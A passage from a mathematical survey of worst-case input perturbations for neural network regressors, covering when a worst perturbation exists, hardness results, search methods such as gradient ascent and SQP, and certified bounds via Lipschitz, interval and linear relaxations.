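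Here J is continuous and the ball is closed, bounded and convex, but the existence proof fails because a sequence in the ball need not have a convergent subsequence. For example, any two of the unit perturbations in coordinates 1, 2, 3 and so on are √2 apart, so no subsequence of them converges.

Whether an operator reaches its norm also depends on the choice of norms. If the input and output are both measured by the supremum of their absolute entries, the perturbation (1, 1, 1, …) is allowed. Its output has entries that approach 1, so the output has norm 1 and the same operator does reach its norm.

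### Conditions that restore existence

One remedy is to restrict the perturbed inputs to a compact set. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, consider input functions that lie between fixed lower and upper bounds and whose slope never exceeds a constant. The slope bound prevents ever faster oscillation, so every sequence of such functions has a uniformly convergent subsequence. The limit may have corners, so the set is closed only if the slope bound allows them.

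A covariance weighting can also guarantee that a worst perturbation exists. In an infinite-dimensional space, a random input with a finite mean squared size has variances with a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero. *Optimal-order bounds on the rate of convergence to normality* (2009) gives a short proof that the input's covariance operator is compact, meaning that it maps bounded sets to sets with compact closure. Its square root is then compact too. By a lemma in *The Relation Between Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2018), a compact operator maps a closed ball of a Hilbert space (a complete space with an inner product) onto a compact set. The perturbations e = Σ^(1/2)u with ‖u‖_2 ≤ δ therefore form a compact set, so every continuous network has a worst one among them.

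In the example, let coordinate n have variance 1/n². The weighted operator then multiplies coordinate n by (1 − 1/n)/n, which gives 0, 0.25, 0.222, 0.188 and so on, decreasing from the second value. A worst perturbation now exists. It changes only the second coordinate and causes damage of 0.25δ. Under the identity weighting, the example still has no worst perturbation, because every coordinate has the same variance and the total variance is infinite.

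The linearised problem in a Hilbert space also has a solution if J is compact, even when the ball is not. Any J with finitely many outputs is compact, so the counterexample must have infinitely many outputs as well as inputs. For Fourier neural operators, J is generally not compact. Each layer adds a compact integral over the whole domain to a non-compact local term, which multiplies the function's value at each point by a matrix.

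For a single output, *Optimal response for stochastic differential equations in 𝕋^d* (2026) shows more generally that a continuous linear function reaches its maximum on any closed, bounded and convex set in a Hilbert space. Convexity is essential here. For example, the function −(e_1 + e_2/2 + e_3/3 + …) takes the values −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on at the perturbations with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. These perturbations form a closed and bounded set, but the function never reaches its supremum of 0 on that set.

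Outside Hilbert spaces, a worst perturbation may not exist even when the network has only one output. Suppose a network outputs the integral of a signal over the first half of an hour minus its integral over the second half, and the perturbation must be continuous and at most δ in absolute value. The output would change most if the perturbation were +δ in the first half and −δ in the second, but a continuous function cannot jump between these values. Continuous perturbations can therefore get arbitrarily close to the largest change in output without reaching it.

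A small change to the operator can remove these failures. For example, replacing every factor from the hundredth onwards with 1 changes the operator by 0.01 and gives it a worst perturbation. According to *A compendium of research in operator algebras and operator theory* (2025), the operators that reach their norm are dense among the bounded operators on a Hilbert space, so an arbitrarily small change is always enough.

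### What a grid does

Computers work with finitely many coordinates, so the original proof applies. If the example keeps only the first N coordinates, the maximum damage is 1 − 1/N, and the worst perturbation changes only the last coordinate. As N grows, the damage converges to 1, but the perturbation moves to a new coordinate each time. An analyst should therefore check whether the computed perturbation also converges as the grid gets finer.

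A search on the grid can also miss damaging perturbations. Hsiang and colleagues give an example on the interval from 0 to 1 with eight equally spaced grid points. The perturbation 0.1 · (1 − cos(16πx)) is zero at all eight points, so the search cannot detect it, but its average over the interval is 0.1. Their operator preserves the average of its input and removes the fast oscillation, so its output shifts by 0.1 everywhere. A worst perturbation of the discretised network therefore solves only the discretised problem.

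### More than one worst perturbation

A search can settle the tie between e and −e by evaluating the real network at both. Other ties depend on the Jacobian.

For p = 2 and q = ∞, two rows of J may share the largest 2-norm. For example, both rows of J = [[3, 4], [5, 0]] have 2-norm 5. At δ = 1, the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) changes the outputs by (5, 3), and (1, 0) changes them by (3, 5). These two perturbations and their negatives are the four worst perturbations.

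Under p = 1, tied columns can give a few solutions or infinitely many. If a network has one output and gradient (5, 5), the perturbations (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of the two, such as (0.3, 0.7), change the prediction by 5. If J is the identity matrix and q = 2, the two single-input perturbations still tie, each changing the output by 1, but an equal mixture changes it by only 0.707.

For p = q = 2, ties come from repeated singular values. The matrix [[3, −4], [4, 3]] stretches every perturbation by a factor of 5, so every point on the circle of radius δ is optimal. A zero in the gradient also creates ties when p = ∞. With gradient (20, 0), the perturbation of the second input can take any value within its limits without affecting the result. Gupta and colleagues' sign rule sets it to zero.

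The worst perturbation is least ambiguous when the network has one output and the norm has 1 < p < ∞. The norm ball then has no flat faces, so if the gradient is non-zero, exactly one direction raises the prediction most, and the opposite direction lowers it most.

Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If retraining changes J from diag(3.01, 3) to diag(3, 3.01), the maximum under p = q = 2 stays at 3.01δ, but the worst perturbation switches from the first input to the second. The size of the worst case is therefore more stable than its direction. An analyst who wants to know which input is most dangerous should also look at inputs whose effect is nearly as large.

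### Existence and computation

The Weierstrass theorem gives no method for finding the maximiser. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (Boche, Pohl and Poor, 2025) describes what an algorithm can achieve if running time is no concern. It calls a number computable if an algorithm can approximate it to any requested accuracy and guarantee that accuracy. For a computable continuous function on a closed box, the optimal value is always computable, and so is the optimiser if it is unique. If there are several optimisers, some or all of them may not be computable. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) credits Ernst Specker with this last result.

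A grid search explains the difference. If moving e by a distance h changes the error by at most Lh, and every allowed perturbation lies within h of a grid point, then the error at the best grid point is within Lh of the maximum. The search can also discard every region where the error is provably below the maximum. As the grid gets finer, the remaining regions shrink to the maximiser if it is unique, but if there are several, the regions do not shrink to a single point and no general rule can select one maximiser.

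For most purposes, a perturbation whose damage is provably close to the maximum is good enough, even if it lies far from every true maximiser. The main obstacle is the computing time needed to find one. A grid with 100 values for each of the ten continuous inputs in the flight data has 10^20 points, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 3,000 years.

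## Why is the problem hard for nonlinear networks?

A linear model always has a worst perturbation on the boundary of the feasible set, but a nonlinear network's worst perturbation may lie in the interior. A nonlinear network may also have many local maxima, which are perturbations that no small change makes more damaging. Finding one does not show whether a more damaging one exists.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the problem is hard because T is nonlinear, the quantity being maximised is a norm, and the objective has kinks when q is 1 or ∞. They add that each search has to be fast, because judging a network means solving the problem separately for each record in a large dataset.

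### Norms and kinks

A concave function, whose graph curves downwards, is easy to maximise because every local maximum is also a global one. A norm is convex, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl and its largest values lie on the boundary of the allowed set. Even a linear model with one input can therefore have two local maxima. If T(x) = x, x = 0, y = −0.2 and δ = 1, the error |e + 0.2| is 1.2 at e = 1 and 0.8 at e = −1, but drops to 0 at e = −0.2. With many inputs, there can be many local maxima on the boundary, which is why the problem is NP-hard for some norm pairs even when the network is linear.

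For a linear model, convexity at least limits the search to the boundary. Every allowed perturbation is a weighted average of boundary points, so the argument that led to the corners of the diamond for p = 1 also applies.

The output norm adds more kinks. For q = 1, the objective has a kink wherever the error in one output is zero, and for q = ∞, wherever two outputs tie for the largest error. The gradient does not exist at these points, and Gupta and colleagues do not apply their gradient-based refinement to these norms. The norm's kinks point downwards, like the bottom of a V, so they never create a peak by themselves. ReLU kinks can point either way, because max(0, x) bends upwards at zero but bends downwards when multiplied by a negative weight. A downward bend can turn a rising output into a falling one.

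### A peak made of three ReLUs

Consider a network with one input and one output:

T(x) = x + 10 max(0, x − 0.4) − 20 max(0, x − 0.5) + 10 max(0, x − 0.6)

At x = 0 the prediction is 0, which we take as the reference, and the slope is 1. With δ = 1, the linearised problem predicts a largest deviation of 1.0, at e = 1 and e = −1. Evaluating the real network at both points gives exactly 1.0 each time, so the linear prediction looks perfect. Between them, however, the output does this:

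| e | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(e) | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The worst perturbation is e = 0.5, which uses only half the budget and causes a deviation of 1.5. Running the real network on a few candidate perturbations measures their deviations correctly, but it cannot rule out a worse one.

A gradient search can miss the peak as well. Suppose it starts at e = 0.01 and each step is 0.05 times the slope. After eight steps it reaches 0.41, where the slope is 11, so the next step takes it to 0.96, past the peak. The search ends at the boundary, where the deviation is 1.0. A search that starts at −0.01 goes to −1.

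Narrower peaks are harder to find. If the half-width is w instead of 0.1, and the weights are 1/w, −2/w and 1/w instead of 10, −20 and 10, the peak still reaches 1.5, but only an interval about w wide gives a deviation above 1.0. A perturbation drawn at random from the feasible set lands in that interval about 5% of the time when w = 0.1 and about 0.05% of the time when w = 0.001. The network has three ReLUs in both cases, though its steepest slope rises from 11 to 1,001.

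### Linear regions

The example is linear on each of four intervals, with slopes 1, 11, −9 and 1. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in the same way. Each neuron is either on, passing its value through, or off, outputting zero. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is a linear map plus a constant, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

An exact method can therefore solve a linear-model problem in each region that the feasible set meets and keep the best result. For one output and p = 1 or ∞, each region requires two linear programs, one to maximise a linear function under linear inequalities and one to minimise it, and both take polynomial time. For one output and p = 2, the problems are still convex. With several outputs, even a single region can be hard. For example, when p = q = 2, the trust-region method solves the linearised problem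 on a whole ball, but the sides of a region may cut that ball into a more complicated shape.

The main obstacle is the number of regions. The n neurons of the first hidden layer cut a d-dimensional input space along n hyperplanes, which create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each later layer cuts every existing region again. Gupta and colleagues' network for power-plant data has 4 inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons. Its first layer creates at most 386 regions and its second cuts each into at most 57, which gives at most 22,002, few enough for a computer to examine them all. Their network for red wine has 11 inputs, and the 100 neurons of its first hidden layer alone can create about 1.6 × 10^14 regions.

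### What NP-hardness means here

Complexity theorists usually turn an optimisation problem into a yes-or-no question, which here is whether some allowed perturbation causes damage of at least t. A yes is easy to confirm given the right evidence. The obvious evidence is the perturbation itself, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that guessing real numbers doesn't work without a limit on how many digits it takes to write them down. The paper instead uses the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as evidence. Given the right pattern, a linear program finds a suitable input if the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear.

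NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. In the perturbation problem, a no answer is harder to confirm than a yes, because it must hold for every allowed perturbation, and nobody knows of short evidence that can always prove this.

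The same paper proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some valid input gives a valid output, even for networks with one layer and simple conditions on the inputs and outputs. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved hardness for one hidden layer and one output. Earlier proofs for a single output needed an unbounded number of layers.

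### How a network can encode a hard problem

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) builds hard networks from three-ReLU spikes like the one above. The construction starts from the multicoloured clique problem. Given a graph whose points have k colours, the task is to pick one point of each colour so that an edge joins every two chosen points.

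Suppose the red points are labelled 1 and 2, the green points 4 and 8, and the blue points 13 and 21. All sums of two labels are different, so each sum identifies its pair. The network has one input per colour, and its output is a sum of spikes of height 1. One set of spikes adds to the output when an input matches a label of its colour. Another set adds to the output when two inputs have the same sum as the two labels of an edge. If the edges are 2–4, 2–21 and 4–21, the spikes in this second set are at 6, 23 and 25.

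The input (2, 4, 21) hits six spikes, the most that any input can hit, so the output is 6. Without the edge 4–21, the graph has no clique and the output never exceeds 5. The complete network needs one hidden layer of 27 ReLUs, three for each point and each edge. An algorithm that found the maximum output of every such network in polynomial time would also find cliques in polynomial time.

All the relevant inputs lie in a box where each coordinate ranges from 0 to some number M. This box is the feasible set for p = ∞, Σ = I and δ = M/2 around a record whose entries all equal M/2. The output is never negative, so it equals the deviation when y = 0. Finding the worst deviation exactly is therefore NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output over a bounded feasible set.

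Approximating the worst deviation is also hard. Subtracting 5 from the output in the example makes the maximum 1 if the graph has a clique and at most 0 if it does not, so an estimate of the maximum within any factor would distinguish the two cases. Froese and colleagues use this to rule out approximating the maximum output over a polyhedron within any factor. The worst perturbation problem, however, uses the absolute deviation, and the shifted output can be as low as −5. Adding a second hidden layer with a single ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the largest deviation from y = 0 is 1 if there is a clique and exactly 0 otherwise. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore estimate the worst deviation to within even a factor of a million for every network with two hidden layers.

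### Few inputs and many layers

This construction has one input per colour, so the result also limits what is possible when a network has few inputs. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that goes through the layers in order, cuts each region with the next layer's hyperplanes, and discards empty or flat pieces. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n neurons per layer, its running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. This is polynomial for fixed d and h, and the algorithm finds the maximum output over any polyhedron where one exists.

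However, the exponent grows quickly. An algorithm with a running time of, say, 2^d · N², where N is the size of the description, would be far faster than one that takes N^d steps. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, it would need about 10^9 steps instead of 10^30. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in a running time where d affects only a factor that does not involve N, such as 2^d here.

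A fixed-parameter algorithm runs in time bounded by a fixed polynomial in the problem size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on a parameter, here the number of inputs d. A problem is W[1]-hard if such an algorithm for it would also give one for finding cliques of size k in a graph, with k as the parameter. After decades of work on cliques, most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists for them. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain presumably harder problems. The ICLR 2026 version of the work states the W[1] result for one hidden layer. The extended version of September 2026 proves that with h hidden layers, approximating the maximum within any factor is W[h]-hard in d.

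Enumerating the regions is also close to the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis states that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables, even for a simple type of formula. Froese and colleagues proved that, under this hypothesis, the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when d is fixed. They also ruled out exponents proportional to the sum of d and the depth. It remains open whether the exponent can have a smaller constant factor, as in n^(d/2) for one hidden layer.

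The problem stays hard with few inputs if the depth is unlimited. The function 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 20 times in a row takes 40 neurons and gives a function of one input with 2^20 (about a million) linear pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses deep networks of this kind to show that estimating the steepest slope to within a factor below 22/21 is NP-hard, even for one input between 0 and 1.

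Froese and colleagues went further and ruled out every factor, both for the steepest slope and for the maximum output. Their network takes one input, a number with k digits. The early layers extract the digits, for example splitting 347 into 3, 4 and 7, and the later layers use them as separate inputs.

### Lipschitz constants

Many hardness results concern the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A perturbation of size δ changes the prediction by at most Lδ. For a ReLU network with one output, L is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all linear regions.

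A proof that the Lipschitz constant L is hard to compute over all of space does not automatically show that the worst perturbation of a given record x is hard to find, because L does not measure how far a steep slope extends or where it lies relative to x. In the three-ReLU example, L is 11, which guarantees only that the deviation at δ = 1 is at most 11. The true maximum is 1.5, because the steep slope extends for a distance of only 0.1.

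Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing L exactly in the 2-norm is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) studied the constant within a chosen set of inputs. They showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network's description.

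For one class of networks the two problems coincide. An input-convex network has no negative weights after its first layer, and its output is a convex function of its inputs. The simplest example has one hidden layer, no constant terms and output weights of 1:

f(x) = max(0, a_1ᵀx) + … + max(0, a_nᵀx)

Take x = 0 as the record and f(0) = 0 as the reference. Each term is the larger of 0 and a_iᵀe, so f(e) is the largest value of (Σ a_i)ᵀe over all ways of choosing which neurons to include in the sum. For a given choice, the best e of length δ points along the sum. Hence

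max of f(e) over ‖e‖₂ ≤ δ = δ · (length of the longest sum of some of the a_i) = δL

For a_1 = (2, 1), a_2 = (−1, 2) and a_3 = (0, −2), the longest sum of any subset is a_1 + a_2 = (1, 3), with length √10 ≈ 3.162. The worst perturbation is δ(0.316, 0.949), which switches the third neuron off. The number of possible sums doubles with each added neuron, from eight for three neurons to about 10^30 for 100.

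Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. It stays hard even when every neuron has integer weights, at most nine of them non-zero. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, proved W[1]-hardness for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. The identity above holds for these norms too, with the dual norm in place of the length, so their result also applies to the worst perturbation at x = 0. Das and colleagues describe two other independent proofs from about the same time, one by Cao, Qi and Wang for the same norms and one by a pipeline of AI agents for the 2-norm.

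| Proved by | What is hard to compute | Hidden layers | Inputs considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virmaux and Scaman | L in the 2-norm, exactly | 1 | all of space |
| Jordan and Dimakis | L for p = 1 and ∞, within a nearly linear factor | 2 | a chosen set |
| Froese and colleagues | L for every p, exactly | 1 or more | all of space |
| Froese and colleagues | L for every p, within any factor | 2 or more | all of space |
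| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | L of a convex network in the 2-norm, exactly | 1 | all of space, or the unit ball |
| Das and colleagues | L of a convex network for rational p between 1 and ∞, exactly | 1 | all of space |

### What convexity makes easier

For an input-convex network, the largest fall in the prediction is easy to find at any record, because minimising a convex function over a convex set is a standard problem. Only the largest rise can be hard to find. It occurs on the boundary of the constraint set. For p = 1 the set is a diamond and the largest rise is at one of its 2d corners, so 2d evaluations of the network are enough. For p = ∞ the set is a box with 2^d corners, and checking them all is manageable for 10 or 20 inputs, whatever the number of neurons.

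For p = 2, a rough answer, with an error of 10%, still takes little computation when there are few inputs, but the computation needed for high accuracy grows quickly as inputs are added. In the one-layer example, an analyst can spread test directions evenly over the sphere, find the neurons that each direction switches on, and keep the longest sum. The number of directions needed for a relative error ε grows as a power of 1/ε, and the power is proportional to d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that no deterministic algorithm can make that power independent of d unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

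### The weighting matrix does not remove the difficulty

An invertible Σ cannot make the problem easy in general. Since Σ^(1/2) can be absorbed into the first layer, any network that is hard under the identity weighting has an equally hard counterpart under Σ, obtained by multiplying the first-layer weights by Σ^(−1/2). The hardness proof by Froese, Grillo and Skutella also supports this, because it holds for every set of inputs that contains a ball of positive radius. Every feasible set with δ > 0 and a positive definite Σ contains such a ball, whatever the value of p.

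Fixing some of the inputs can make the search easier, because the network then depends on fewer variables. If only two of the eleven red-wine inputs can vary, the 100 neurons of the first layer create at most 5,051 regions instead of 1.6 × 10^14.

### Hard problems and trained networks

As with matrices, hardness refers to the worst cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier, especially when the budget is small. A first-layer neuron with weights w and constant b can switch on or off within the feasible set only if

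|wᵀx + b| ≤ δ‖Σ^(1/2) w‖_p*

If a network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and only ten of them can switch on or off, at most 2^10 = 1,024 on/off patterns are possible. If no neuron in any layer can switch, the linearised problem is exact. In the three-ReLU example, this holds for every δ below 0.4. Branch-and-bound methods exploit neurons that cannot switch.

It is less clear which general property of trained networks would guarantee that the problem is easy. Sparse connections and small weights are not enough, because the networks with one hidden layer that Froese and colleagues constructed have both, and the problem is still hard for them. They conclude that keeping the number of regions small would require very specific assumptions, and that it is unclear whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

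A network can also be trained so that its worst case is easy to bound. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) describes a regressor trained this way. An attack raised its mean relative error to 16.40%, and the certified upper bound was 16.84%, so the true worst-case mean is known to within half a percentage point. For a network with standard training, the same kind of bound was 50.09%. However, the network trained to be easy to bound was less accurate on unperturbed inputs, with an error of 10.78%, about 4 percentage points higher than the standard network's.

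## How are damaging perturbations computed, and how can the worst case be bounded?

The change in prediction caused by any allowed perturbation is a lower bound on the worst case, which is the largest change that any of them can cause. A certificate, which is a proof that covers all allowed perturbations at once, gives an upper bound. Suppose a search finds an allowed perturbation that changes a flight prediction by 13 minutes, and a certificate rules out changes above 20. The worst case then lies between 13 and 20 minutes. This is acceptable to an airline that can tolerate 25 minutes and unacceptable to one that can tolerate only 10, but an airline with a limit of 15 would need tighter bounds to decide.

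The maximum of the linearised problem can be above or below the true largest deviation, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. For T(x) = tanh(x) at x = 0 with δ = 1, the linearised maximum is 1.0 and the true value is 0.76. For the three-ReLU network of the previous section, the linearised maximum is also 1.0, but the true value is 1.5. A valid lower bound requires running the real network on the perturbation.

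### The two-step method

Gupta and colleagues compute a perturbation in two steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian J at x, form M = JΣ^(1/2), and use the closed-form solutions to find the vectors u with ‖u‖_p = 1 that maximise ‖Mu‖_q. Each gives a candidate e = δΣ^(1/2)u.
2. Run the real network on every candidate and keep the one with the largest ‖T(x + e) − y‖_q.

The paper has "minimize" in the first step, which must be a misprint for "maximize", because u = 0 would minimise the objective and leave the input unchanged. The same error occurs in the description of the optional refinement below.

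The first step assumes that y equals T(x), so it cannot distinguish between e and −e. The second step uses the true y to choose the sign. In the flight example, it chooses the perturbation that gives an error of 13 minutes over its opposite, which gives an error of 7. If the first step misses the best direction, the second cannot recover it. In the earlier two-output example, where the residual changed the best direction, the method would stop at an error of 3.606, below the maximum of 4.

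For 1 < q < ∞, Gupta and colleagues suggest refining the result by projected gradient ascent, with a step length chosen by Armijo's rule, which shortens a trial step until the objective improves enough. In the two-output example, the refinement would climb from 3.606 towards 4. In their tests with q = 2, it improved the result only marginally. However, all their networks have one output, so the residual affects only the sign of the perturbation and the refinement could gain only from nonlinearity. It gains nothing on the three-ReLU network, where both candidates are local maxima.

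### Gradient ascent in whitened coordinates

Projected gradient ascent alternates between a step that increases the objective and a projection, which replaces a point outside the feasible set with the nearest point inside it. It is simplest in the whitened coordinates u. For q = 2, one step is

new u = P(u + η Σ^(1/2) J(x + e)ᵀ (T(x + e) − y)), with e = Σ^(1/2)u

where η sets the step length and P projects onto the plain p-norm ball of radius δ. The projection depends on p. Take the point (2, 0.5) and δ = 1:

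- For p = 2, dividing by the length gives (0.970, 0.243).
- For p = ∞, clipping each entry to the range from −1 to 1 gives (1, 0.5).
- For p = 1, one subtracts the same amount from every absolute value, stopping at zero, until they add up to 1. This gives (1, 0).

Erdemir and colleagues treat projection and rescaling as the same operation for every p, but the two agree only for p = 2. Rescaling (2, 0.5) to unit norm gives (1, 0.25) for p = ∞ and (0.8, 0.2) for p = 1.

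Balda and colleagues take K steps, each of size δ/K in the p-norm, and linearise the loss again before each one. The total perturbation never exceeds δ in that norm, so no projection is needed. As printed, their algorithm returns the perturbation from before the last step, which is zero when K = 1. On a network that colours grey images, repeated linearisation reduced the output's signal-to-noise ratio by more than 10 decibels (10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold increase in mean squared error). On autoencoders for handwritten digits, solving the linearised problem once was competitive with repeated linearisation.

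Fixed-size steps also help on the three-ReLU network. A search that starts in the positive direction with steps of 0.05 reaches the peak at e = 0.5 after ten steps. It spends its remaining ten steps moving back and forth around the peak, so it has to keep the best perturbation it has visited. The earlier gradient search jumped over the peak because its steps grew with the slope.

Random restarts are another remedy. If the steps are very short, every start between 0 and 0.6, or 30% of the feasible set, leads to the peak, so ten random starts have about a 97% chance of finding it. But a narrower peak requires shorter steps. At a half-width of 0.001 the slope is 1,001, so η has to be about 0.000001 to keep a step within the peak, and a search starting near 0 then needs about 500,000 steps to reach the peak.

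### Rescaling onto a tilted ellipsoid

With p = 2 and correlated inputs, the feasible set in the original coordinates is a tilted ellipsoid. Rescaling a point towards the centre until it satisfies the constraint puts it on the surface, but usually not at the nearest feasible point. For the correlation of 0.9 and δ = 1, rescaling (2, 0) gives (0.436, 0), which is 1.56 away from the original point, while the nearest feasible point, (0.898, 0.616), is 1.26 away.

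To compute the projection of a point z, one solves

e = (I + μΣ^(−1))^(−1) z

and adjusts the number μ until eᵀΣ^(−1)e = δ². In the example μ is about 0.61.

Rescaling and true projection can lead a search to different endpoints. For the gradient g = (1, 0), the earlier search with rescaling stopped at (0.436, 0). Steps along g followed by true projection converge to the maximiser (1, 0.9), where g is perpendicular to the ellipsoid's surface.

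Whitened coordinates avoid this problem by changing the direction of the gradient step. A step along Σ^(1/2)g in u moves e along Σg, which here is (1, 0.9). Rescaling is unaffected, because scaling u scales e by the same factor. Erdemir and colleagues' search, which steps along g and rescales, would therefore need only one correction for p = 2, stepping along Σg instead.

### Sequential quadratic programming

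Gradient methods use only slopes, whereas sequential quadratic programming also uses curvature. At each iteration, it replaces the objective with a quadratic model and the constraints with linear approximations, solves this simpler problem, and moves to or towards its solution. Weather forecasters use solvers of this kind for their version of the worst-perturbation problem.

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, used this method on classifiers to look for the smallest change in the 2-norm that produces a chosen wrong label. The method converges only from a good starting point, and for a network with n inputs, computing the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) takes about as much work as n forward and n backward passes. They therefore ran about 2,000 first-order iterations, which need less computation, before about 20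 second-order ones. On a normally trained digit classifier, the median perturbation had length 1.22, compared with 1.24 to 1.31 for four other attacks. On two networks trained to resist perturbations, one of those attacks did slightly better.

For a ReLU regressor with q = 2, the network is linear within each region, so its second derivatives there are zero. The quadratic model at the current point therefore equals the squared length of the sum of the residual and JΣ^(1/2)d, where d is the step in u. Maximising this model over a ball is the trust-region subproblem, which can be solved efficiently. However, the model is only valid within the current region, so at x = 0 it fails to reveal the three-ReLU peak, as does the gradient.

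### Choosing signs, and the size of the Jacobian

For the pair (∞, 2), solving the linearised problem means choosing a sign for every input, which is NP-hard. Balda and colleagues use a greedy rule. They sort the columns of J from longest to shortest, give the first a plus sign, and give each later column the sign that makes its inner product with the running sum positive. For the greenhouse Jacobian, the columns are (5, −2) and (1, 3), with inner product −1. The rule therefore picks (1, −1), which is optimal.

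The rule can miss the maximum with three inputs. If the columns are (6, 0), (1, 5) and (2, −4), it chooses the signs +, + and −, and the output change is (5, 9), with length 10.30. Reversing the first sign gives (−7, 9), with length 11.40, which is the maximum. Trying each single sign change at the end can therefore improve the result with little extra computation.

Balda and colleagues state that the rule has no optimality guarantee, but a weak one follows from the construction. Adding a column with the preferred sign increases the squared length of the sum by at least the squared length of that column. The final squared length is thus at least the sum of all the squared column lengths, which puts the result within a factor of √n of the maximum. (If an inner product is zero, the sign has to be plus or minus, not zero, or the input stays where it is.)

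Storing J can be impossible for large networks. An autoencoder for colour images of 680 × 480 pixels has 979,200 inputs and as many outputs, so J has nearly 10^12 entries and takes about 3.8 terabytes at four bytes each. Balda and colleagues therefore use the gradient of the squared error, 2Jᵀ(T(x + e) − y), which a single backward pass computes without forming J. For p = q = 2, power iteration also avoids storing J, because it needs only products of J and Jᵀ with vectors.

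### Lipschitz and interval bounds

A Lipschitz bound is the simplest certificate. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the network in whitened coordinates, from the p-norm to the q-norm, the perturbed prediction is within ‖r‖_q + δL of y, where r is the residual. Computing L exactly is hard, but when no activation function has a slope above 1, the layers give

L ≤ ‖W_1Σ^(1/2)‖_p→p₁ · ‖W_2‖_p₁→p₂ ⋯ ‖W_m‖_p₍m−1₎→q

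for a network with m layers. The weighting matrix appears only in the first factor, and the intermediate norms are free, so the analyst can often choose ones that are easy to compute.

The product can be too large to be useful for deep networks. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, obtained values between 10^12 and 10^23 for image classifiers with up to 34 layers. For one of the deepest, the largest gradient norm they measured on test images was 13.7. The measured value can't serve as a certificate, because the slope may be steeper between the test images.

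For the three-ReLU network, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 41. The absolute values of the output weights 10, −20 and 10 contribute 40, and the direct term x contributes 1. The exact Lipschitz constant is 11.

Interval bounds come from passing a range of values through the network one operation at a time. With x between −1 and 1, the three ReLUs, which switch on at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, have a minimum of 0 and maxima of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. After applying the output weights and adding the direct term, the output is at most 1 + 6 − 0 + 4 = 11 and at least −1 + 0 − 10 + 0 = −11. This bound is loose because no single x attains all these extremes. The first and third ReLUs reach their maxima only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5, not the 0 used in the upper bound.

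### Linear relaxations

Linear relaxations keep track of how the neurons depend on the same input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method behind α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

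If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line, so there is no error. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a single linear function of the input that is never below the network's output.

In the three-ReLU network, the upper lines for the first and third ReLUs are 0.3(x + 1) and 0.2(x + 1). Substituting them gives

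T(x) ≤ 6x + 5 − 20α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 11 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.3, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 8 everywhere. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of −6.6, so the deviation is at most 8. α,β-CROWN uses gradient methods to find good values of α. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an imperfect search only makes the bound looser.

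If the final bound is aᵀe + b, its maximum over the weighted set is b + δ‖Σ^(1/2)a‖_p*, which again uses the dual norm. Erdemir and colleagues derived a certificate of this kind for classifiers. Their formula has Ω^(−1) where the derivation requires its transpose. For p = 2, this error cancels the misplaced transpose in their definition of Ω, so the resulting term is correct.

### Branch and bound

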